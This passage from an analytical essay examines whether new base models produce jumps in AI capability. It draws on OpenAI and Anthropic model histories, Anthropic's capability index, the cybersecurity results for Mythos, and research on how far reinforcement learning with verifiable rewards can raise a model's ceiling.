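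Even statements from OpenAI's leaders can be hard to match to a model. In March 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was using its site in Abilene, Texas, to train what he thought would be the best model in the world. Thompson thinks he was probably talking about GPT-6, while Nesov thinks he meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was then training with reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over GPT-5.2

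Nesov has several reasons to think that GPT-5.2 had a new base. Its cutoff was eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, and its price was 40% higher. GPT-5.1 and related models also recall deaths from late 2023 unusually badly, while GPT-5.2 doesn't. By December 2025, OpenAI may have had enough Nvidia B200 servers to run a larger model. These servers have more than twice the memory of the H100 servers that GPT-4o was designed for. OpenAI would also have wanted to test a new design on a smaller model before committing to GPT-5.5. Nesov concedes that each of these arguments is weak and relies on them in combination.

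Press reports from late 2025 fit his account but don't settle it. The Information described two OpenAI projects to improve pretraining, code-named Shallotpeat and Garlic. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said work on Garlic had solved important problems and improved on the much larger GPT-4.5. Some outsiders have matched Shallotpeat to GPT-5.2 and Garlic to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Nesov thinks both projects may only have been preparation for GPT-5.5.

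However, The Next Web called GPT-5.5 the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. If that is correct, GPT-5.2 was not built on a new base. Brockman said that "maybe two years' worth of research" was coming to fruition in GPT-5.5, which would be an odd description if OpenAI had introduced another new base four months earlier. thezvi also reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-5.2 predicts code little better than GPT-4, which makes a larger and better base less likely.

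SemiAnalysis claimed more broadly that OpenAI completed no full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model between GPT-4o and late 2025. GPT-5.2 could still have had a new base model if that base was modest in size or if OpenAI finished the run at the very end of the period, though people often cite the claim as evidence that it didn't. The claim is harder to reconcile with GPT-4.5, a very large model released in that period. It can be right only if it excludes models that OpenAI never deployed widely.

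GPT-5.2 may well have had a new base of modest size, or an old one with so much mid-training that it behaves like a new one in these tests. It is unlikely to have been a big advance in pretraining, given its loss. Nesov himself says that the difference between retraining a model of the same design and refreshing it doesn't matter much to his argument. It does matter for the count:

| Base models counted | Average gap in months |
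|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 | 12.4 |
| The same, plus GPT-5.2 | 9.3 |
| The same, plus GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.2 | 10.4 |
| The same, plus both | 8.3 |

If the new base instead arrived with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, as thezvi's reading of the losses might suggest, the averages stay the same, but the gap after GPT-4.5 becomes 11.3 months and the gap before GPT-5.5 becomes 2.5 months.

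These figures use release dates, and OpenAI now releases models sooner after training them. By Thompson's dates, it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, but finished training GPT-5.5 only about a month before release. The three gaps between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 average about 14 months when measured from the end of training, rather than 12.4. The delay before release can't shrink by another six months, so a forecaster who extrapolates from release dates alone will expect new bases slightly too soon.

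OpenAI can also work on two generations at once. Thompson estimates that it pretrained GPT-6 from about January to July 2026. If so, that run began before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and a four-month gap between releases doesn't mean that OpenAI can make a base model in four months.

### Anthropic and Google

For the other two laboratories, almost everything about lineage is inference. Amodei's statement that Claude 3.6 and 3.7 had improved mainly through post-training suggests that Anthropic kept one base from mid-2024 into 2025, but he didn't say which later model replaced it. The most plausible new bases since then are these:

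| Laboratory | Model | Date | Evidence for a new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | Inferred by Nesov, from its apparent scale |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | Inferred from capability and price |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Inferred by Nesov, from its apparent scale |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Inferred from the name alone |

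Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available by 12 June 2026, about seven months after Opus 4.5. Thompson records that a US government directive suspended it that day. Nesov puts Mythos in a larger size class than Opus, and the prices of the public models are consistent with this. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Claude Opus 4.7. An early version of Mythos existed in February, and Nesov thinks Anthropic could have pretrained it at any time in 2025 and then waited for servers that could run it. The seven months may therefore reflect when hardware arrived more than the pace of pretraining.

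Anthropic also sells Opus and Fable side by side, so a new base for one line doesn't necessarily replace the base of the other. We could measure the time between new bases for each line or for the whole company, and the company-wide gap would be shorter. The only statement about lineage from late 2026 is TecAdmin's report that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. They therefore count as one base, but the report doesn't establish whether it is newer than Mythos 5's.

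Google went about eleven months between new base models, if Gemini 4 Argon has a new base. The name is poor evidence that it does, since OpenAI often gives new version numbers to models built on old bases. It's also unclear whether Argon, Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen share one base. If they don't, Google introduced several within five weeks.

### Does "every nine to twelve months" fit?

It fits OpenAI's average pace but doesn't predict individual gaps well. Three of the four averages above fall within the range or close to its upper end, and the fourth is just below it. Individual gaps, however, run from about four months to 14, and if GPT-5.2 doesn't count, only the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 falls inside the range. The gaps were also uneven before 2023. By Thompson's dates, OpenAI took eight months to get from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and 15 from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

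The average also depends on GPT-4.5, which never became OpenAI's main model. Users of the main model waited 19 months after GPT-4o for a new base if GPT-5.2 had one, or 23 months if GPT-5.5 was the first that did. A leap account of the products people use should give these gaps more weight than the average.

A forecaster who applied the rule in February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out, would have expected the next base model between late November 2025 and late February 2026. The forecast was decent whether or not GPT-5.2 counts as a new base model, since GPT-5.2 came out in that window and GPT-5.5 came out two months after it. Counting from GPT-5.5, the rule predicts the next base model between January and April 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if it has a new base, the rule was wrong by more than four months.

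Google's single gap of about eleven months fits the rule, but that figure relies on a product name. Anthropic's single gap is probably shorter than nine months. Claim 2 therefore reasonably describes OpenAI's average pace since 2023, but there isn't enough evidence to extend it to Google or Anthropic.

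## Does measured capability jump when a new base model arrives?

Two models that Anthropic announced nine days apart in April 2026 provide the clearest test so far. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, is larger than the models in Anthropic's Opus line, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* (reported). Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April as an update to the existing line. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded it was weaker than Mythos Preview. If larger base models bring leaps, Mythos Preview should be well above the level that Anthropic's earlier rate of progress predicts, and Opus 4.7 should be close to it.

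### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's index

Anthropic tracks its own progress with a version of the ECI that it calls the AECI. Mythos Preview's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes the index. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but fits it to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points.

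For Opus 4.7's system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its models up to Opus 4.6, each its best at the time. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, equal to five months of progress at the earlier rate.

The gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than 5.8 points, because the trend line rose in the two months between them. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, the gain was about 8 points, of which the trend accounts for a little over 2. This is clearly larger than an ordinary step, and it came with a larger base model, so it meets both conditions for evidence of a leap.

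The measurement is rough, though. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few results determine its score. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and calls the resulting error bars "quite large". It also says that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Opus 4.7 had a new base model, so comparing the two models shows the effect of a larger base more clearly than the effect of a newer one.

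Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic says the gains it can identify came from human research without significant help from AI. It has not published the details. thezvi attributes the jump to size and says Anthropic worked out how to train a model this large usefully. Both explanations can be true, since a laboratory may need new methods to make a larger model useful. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi cites Opus 4.7's place on the line as support for the size explanation. A method that helped models of every size should have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless it came too late for that model's training.

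### Did progress become two times faster, or four?

Anthropic also tested whether its progress had accelerated. It fitted one line to the models before a chosen break date and another to the models after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean the pace had not changed. Anthropic repeated the test with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and about 4.3.

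With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28 before rounding. Both calculations use the same scores, but the second ratio is higher because the second calculation spreads the jump over two months instead of four and a half.

Suppose that capability always rises by g points a month, and that a single model then lands J points above the line. A new line drawn from a break T months earlier up to that model has this slope ratio:

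ratio = 1 + J / (g × T)

With a J of 5.8 points and a g of 13.6 points a year, J / g is 5.1 months.

| Break before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months, about when Opus 4.6 came out | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months, about when Opus 4.5 came out | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

Anthropic's ratios differ somewhat because it fitted lines through all the models instead of joining two points, and because it has since refitted the index. But the example shows that a single jump can produce any of these ratios even if the underlying pace never changes. Multiplying past progress by 1.86 or 4.28 is therefore not a reliable way to forecast 2027. Anthropic said in April that it didn't know whether the change would last.

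### What happened after the jump

Later models could settle whether Mythos Preview was a single leap or the start of a faster trend. A faster trend would have put each new model further above the old trend line, while a single leap would have left them all about the same distance above it.

Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. It has the same parameters as Fable 5, Anthropic's public version with more safeguards (disclosed). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models puts Mythos 5 about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview, and describes the result as the old trend "simply shifted up". METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also thought the advance was roughly on trend.

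| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, best version tested | April | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

The last two scores come from the system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the score rose by 2.4 points in two months, almost exactly the old rate. From then until September it barely moved. Over the full period of nearly five months, the best score rose by about 3 points, while the old rate would have added 5.5. This looks like a jump followed by slower growth, which is the opposite of what claim 3 predicts for the months between leaps. But the intervals are wide enough that a shortfall of 2 or 3 points could be noise, and Anthropic refits the index for each new system card, so scores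 from different cards aren't exactly comparable.

Opus 5 makes the answer less clear. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the old line, and Anthropic (2026) judged in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Two months later, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 was about 5.8 points above the line, Opus 5 was about 5 points above it and roughly 7 points above Opus 4.8, a step almost as large as Mythos Preview's.

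We don't know what caused Opus 5's gain. The model may have had a new base, which would mean Anthropic had two leaps in four months. Or Anthropic may have improved an existing base through further training, perhaps using what it learned from Mythos, which would mean a step of this size doesn't need a new base. Either way, the larger line led the Opus line on the index for less than four months.

For the models that followed, the available comparisons are on individual tests, where the two lines remained close. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the November models beat Opus 5.5, from September, on nearly every test Anthropic ran. On a private test of finding software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more than Opus 5.5 and 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, so Opus 5.5 found about 4% more than Mythos 5.1, the larger line's best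 model when Opus 5.5 came out. According to a footnote from Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 on the company's other evaluations of this skill. These differences are modest and don't suggest a second jump like April's.

### How large the jump looks from outside Anthropic

The AECI trend covers only Anthropic's models. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI scale and concluded that the industry as a whole had not accelerated. As *Claude Mythos #3* summarises his account, Claude models had long been well behind OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview moved them narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the conversion means much.

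*How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with more detail. It estimates Mythos Preview's ECI in three ways and compares the results with the trend for all laboratories.

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results on benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.4 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with one weak benchmark replaced and several added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
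| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

On Anthropic's own index, the same analysis puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the company's trend. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Opus 4.6 has a public ECI of 155.2, so these estimates put Mythos Preview 5 to 6 points above Anthropic's previous best model. It gained less relative to the industry's trend because other laboratories were already ahead of Opus 4.6.

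A forecaster who wants to know when the best available AI will reach some level should use the trend for the whole industry, where the jump was small. Comparing models from the same laboratory is a better way to find out whether a new base model brings a leap, as Epoch AI argued for Grok 3. thezvi similarly argues that Mythos should have had the same weaknesses on the ECI that held back earlier Claude models. If it no longer trails its rivals, something changed. As with Grok 3, part of the improvement may still come from the laboratory catching up with methods that others already had.

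The size of the jump also depends on how the models are dated. The analysis uses the public release date for other models but the announcement date for Mythos Preview. The public first got a Mythos-class model two months later, with Fable 5, and by then Mythos Preview's score was no longer ahead of the industry's trend. But Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in February, and using that date would make the jump larger.

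### Whether the jump was general

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects that the improvement was narrow. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he wrote that Mythos was "tuned to particular things, not a giant advance towards general intelligence", and that it was no better at biology than the previous model. The biology claim is too strong. thezvi reports a rise from 75.1% to 89% on LAB-Bench FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, compared with 77% for human experts.

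But Marcus is right that the gains were uneven. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model about three months ahead of the industry's trend on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, and a little over one month ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Mythos was on trend on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. GPT-5.5, released the same month, did slightly better than Mythos on two other tests of tool use.

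The most dramatic result, Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, is also the least reliable. That score on an older coding test put the model ten months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had already found that at least 16.4% of the test's 500 problems were faulty, many because their grading rejects correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which is easier if a model has seen the answers in training. Anthropic denies that memorisation is the main reason for the improvement.

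Even Anthropic's own tests don't all rank the models as the AECI does. One measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June, Anthropic ran it again on identical hardware, with these average speedups:

| Model | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 31 times |
| Opus 4.7 | 51 times |
| Mythos Preview | 61 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 33 times |
| Mythos 5 | 70 times |

The update from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 added about 20 to the speedup, twice as much as the move from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, mostly because it tended to stop after one round of follow-up improvements. A model's persistence can affect a result as much as the size of its base model, and developers can change that persistence with further training.

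### A larger jump in cyberattack skills

The best independent evidence for a leap comes from cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Most test exploit development, the process of turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

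*How good is Mythos?* had put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead in the same field, and slightly behind GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that the early comparisons were close because some evaluators had tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because several benchmarks were too easy for both models to show a gap. Harder benchmarks and tests of the April version then did show a gap. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the April version completed a simulated attack on an industrial network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it.

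Epoch AI is less sure about the ability to find vulnerabilities. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding, so gains that appear with a new model can come partly from higher spending.

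Exploit tests also magnify differences, because an attack either works or fails. In a test based on weaknesses in Firefox, Opus 4.8 produced a full attack in 9% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52% and Mythos 5 in 88%, although Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have almost the same AECI. So a leap in one field can be much larger than the change in general capability, or happen when general capability has not changed.

### OpenAI's new base models made less difference

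Brockman confirmed that GPT-5.5 had a new base model, and OpenAI charged twice as much for it as for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the public ECI. The gain was no larger than the roughly 2 points per release expected from steady progress, so the index shows no sign of a leap.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, both apparently built on new, larger base models, but only Mythos Preview was far above its laboratory's previous best. A new base model is therefore not enough to produce a visible leap. OpenAI may have had less new capability to release at once, which would fit thezvi's reading of the published losses.

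Despite its very large pretraining run, GPT-4.5 set no ECI record when it came out in February 2025, because o1 already scored higher.

That result is weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems, because a list of records hides a better base model's contribution when another method has already raised the record. o1-preview and o1 had each raised it by about 6 points in the preceding months, so GPT-4.5 could have beaten the best model from before o1-preview by as much as 11 points without setting a record. A comparison with GPT-4o would be fairer, since OpenAI had not trained either model to reason at length.

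### The largest steps on the public index

The leap account predicts that the largest steps between successive ECI records should come with new base models. The ranking contradicts it at the top:

| Release | Gain over the previous ECI record | New base model? |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | About 6 points | No (reported) |
| o1, December 2024 | About 6 points | No (reported) |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Small | Yes (disclosed) |
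| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | None | Yes (reported) |

The first two steps between records were the largest. Together they added about 12 points in little more than three months, as much as the AECI trend adds in ten or eleven months. The AECI is on a different scale, but the public ECI has risen at a similar rate in recent years. Since both models reportedly reused GPT-4o's base, the most likely cause is their training in long reasoning. Part of the gain also came from using far more inference compute on each answer.

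Mythos Preview ranks near the top when models are compared with earlier ones from the same laboratory. It scores an estimated 5 to 6 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public scale, a gain about as large as each o1 step. It would rank much lower if models were compared with the previous record, which was well above Opus 4.6.

Large steps therefore occur, which is evidence against a perfectly steady climb. They have had at least two causes: a new kind of post-training in 2024 and, probably, a larger base model in 2026. A forecaster who watched only for new base models would have missed the two largest steps. Having more than one cause also makes the third step harder to predict, because nobody knows when new training methods will arrive, while the supply of chips gives at least some warning of a larger base model.

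### Does OpenAI hide its leaps?

Nesov suggests that OpenAI saves most of the RLVR for later versions of a new base model. If so, new base models could still bring leaps in capability, and GPT-5.5 would have only just passed GPT-5.4 because GPT-5.4 was much more heavily trained.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work:

| Model | From the base | Added by RLVR | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
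| Old base, last version | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| New base, first version | 108 | 13 | 121 |
| New base, later version | 108 | 22 | 130 |

Users see a gain of 1 point when the new base model arrives and then a gradual gain of 9 points, although 8 of those 10 points come from the better base. Because the laboratory has spread out the jump, an outsider would credit pretraining with too little of the gain and RLVR with too much.

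OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only about a month after its training ended, which supports this, whereas GPT-5.4 had already been through the whole process. Mythos Preview may also fit. Anthropic had an early version in late February, about six weeks before the announcement, and the April version was much stronger in Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison. If Anthropic used those weeks for further training, that would help explain why Mythos Preview's leap was easier to see. The same logic explains how GPT-4.5, which had a better base but no long reasoning, could score below o1.

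GPT-4.5 also shows a weakness in the hypothesis, since OpenAI never made it the main model and no large gains followed. A better base model leads to later gains only if the laboratory can afford to train it further and serve it, so a small initial gain doesn't guarantee large ones afterwards.

GPT-5.5's cybersecurity results are also hard to reconcile with Nesov's view. RLVR should help most with tasks like these, because a computer can check whether an attack works. If GPT-5.5 had received little RLVR, it should have been weak at cybersecurity relative to its general ability, but Epoch AI found it about three months ahead of the trend. OpenAI may have focused whatever RLVR it did on such tasks, but that is a further assumption.

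The hypothesis doesn't explain o1-preview and o1, the largest steps of all. It assumes laboratories add RLVR gradually, but in 2024 a new form of post-training abruptly raised scores on what was reportedly an old base model. Laboratories also don't publish how much RLVR each version received, so outsiders can't check this central assumption. And OpenAI might release new base models early for other reasons, such as pressure from competitors, rather than to smooth gains in capability.

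The greatest danger with this idea is that if a large step counts as a leap and a small one as a hidden leap, no release could count against the leap account. To be useful, the hypothesis has to predict what happens in the months after the release. Models on a new base should improve faster than the last models on the old base did, without a new training method that could explain the gain.

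## How much can further training add to the same base model?

GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.8 on the public ECI, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0. That is a gain of 21.2 points in about 15 months, or 17 points a year, which is somewhat faster than the index has usually risen. Outsiders infer that the two models share a base. If so, OpenAI made all of this progress by training an old base model further and letting it reason for longer.

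Most of the gain came soon after OpenAI introduced a new training method, and progress then slowed. By December 2024, o1-preview and o1, which reportedly use the same base, had added at least 12 of the 21 points. That left at most 9 points for the next eight months, or about 1.1 a month.

### What if GPT-5 had a different base?

OpenAI has not confirmed the lineage, and outsiders infer it mainly from which dated events each model can recall. If o1 shared GPT-4o's base and GPT-5 had a new one, further training and longer reasoning still account for the first 12 points, but some of the other 9 could have come from the new base. If o1 also had a new base, we can't learn anything about further training from this case.

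Even if the models share a single lineage, RLVR may not have produced the whole gain. Nesov thinks OpenAI updated the old base model by mid-training it before GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. A better base model may also have helped indirectly through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. We don't know whether OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to teach GPT-5, but if it did, part of the gain came from GPT-4.5's pretraining.

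### How RLVR works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup for mathematics. At each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. Every attempt consists of written reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the others at the same problem:

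advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of all 16 attempts

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The training program changes the parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. It limits how much any one token can influence the change. It then repeats this with new attempts from the updated model, often thousands of times.

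The reward applies to the whole attempt, so nobody has to grade each reasoning step. But if all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 16 will contain a success only 1.6% of the time. RLVR therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally, and the base model largely determines which problems those are.

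### Better training or longer answers?

RLVR can make a model more reliable at something its base could already do sometimes, and it can teach the model something new. It can also get the model to reason for longer, which raises the cost of every answer.

Toby Ord estimated how much of the gain comes from longer answers by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from (inferred). He plotted Claude 3.7's scores at several reasoning lengths, and the points lie close to a straight line when length is on a logarithmic scale. He then read off the line's score at Claude 3.6's answer length. That score minus Claude 3.6's actual score is the gain from training. The rest of the improvement, up to Claude 3.7's best score, comes from longer answers.

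| Test | Gain from training (percentage points) | Gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, competition mathematics | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, harder competition mathematics | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers took about 30 times as many tokens, so a tenfold increase in length raised the score by about 19 points. Ord concludes that most of the benefit of RLVR came from the longer reasoning it made possible. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training, based on Claude 3.7 with its extended reasoning switched off. Ord objects that even in that mode, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor.

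His split is easy to misread, though, because it counts a gain that needed both training and longer answers as a gain from longer answers alone. Claude 3.6 would probably not have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much, because nobody had trained it to use so much reasoning productively. The method also relies on a single pair of models from one company, and the line can't stay straight as scores approach 100%. Ord says the more important test would be to see how the line moves when a laboratory uses ten times as much RLVR, but outsiders don't have the data.

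The same uncertainty applies to the 21.2-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-5's score depends on long reasoning, which GPT-4o didn't use, so part of the gain comes from extra inference compute. We can't apply Ord's percentages to ECI points, but his results suggest that this part could be large.

### Does RLVR teach anything new?

Researchers try to distinguish abilities added by further training from those the base model already had by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If RLVR raises its success rate to 70%, users see a large improvement, even though the base model could already find the answer.

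Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this method on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what RLVR can achieve, at least with the methods of the time.

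With enough attempts, a model might guess the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after RLVR. The base version of that model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

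RLVR still matters in practice despite these results, because someone who asks a question once benefits from a model that usually gets it right, and can't easily pick the one good answer out of 256. There was also plenty of ability left to draw out, since with each of six RLVR algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if the base model does set a limit, further training could keep bringing large gains for some time.

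### What happens with longer training?

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL's gains continued on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

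*BroRL* (2025) continued training from the point where this approach had stalled, at 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem. With 512 attempts per problem, scores started rising again. Larger groups of attempts could help because they are more likely to include a rare success. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 512 contains at least one success 40% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a group of 16. But each problem then takes 32 times as many attempts, so laboratories can pass some limits only by spending much more.

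Long training can also produce leaps. In the experiments of *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models from two families had almost no success on certain programming tasks for a long time, then improved abruptly. The tasks were artificial puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. The abrupt improvement is evidence that a model can discover a new procedure through RLVR, and that a narrow ability can leap without any change of base model. In one case, performance collapsed when training continued.

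An overall pass@k score can hide such discoveries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the same training can reduce or increase the number of problems a model solves when it has many attempts. On most mathematics tests, their trained models solved more problems than the base models on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RLVR on mathematics raised the share of problems one model solved on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34.0% to 51.0%. The trained model used fewer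 strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts. These strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. If the base model can already produce complete solutions, RLVR makes them more frequent. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, RLVR can teach it to do so, provided some attempts succeed. If it lacks one of the skills, the developer usually has to teach that skill first. In Qu's experiments, small models that could reliably carry out every step still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of complete worked examples was enough to make RLVR effective.

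Mid-training matters because it can supply missing skills without a new pretraining run. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled study that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did 10.8% better than RLVR alone on hard, unfamiliar tasks, with the same total compute.

RLVR therefore seems mostly to draw out skills the base model already has, and sometimes to teach it new combinations of them. Almost all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than GPT-5 and trained much less. Larger models may have more skills to combine, so RLVR could add more at a leading laboratory than these small experiments suggest.

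### Where the gains level off

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to study how scores grow with RLVR compute. They found that this curve fits well:

score = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the score at the start, A is the ceiling and C is the RLVR compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid, about 56% with ten times that compute and just under 60% with a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase adds much less than the first.

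The fit was good enough to use for forecasting. When based on the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, it closely predicted the run's results up to 100,000 hours. The results were scores on new problems of the same kind as those in training, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of training data and one training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it, but many other popular changes only helped the model reach the same ceiling with less compute. So an individual training run levels off, but a laboratory that keeps finding better methods and new tasks can start on a higher curve before the old one flattens. To outsiders, a series of such curves could look like steady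 progress.

A larger model also raised the ceiling considerably. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with one sixth of the RLVR compute. The two models differ in design and pretraining as well as size, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

### Does a stronger base model make RLVR work better?

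Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess, where small models take little compute to train and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with RLVR on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

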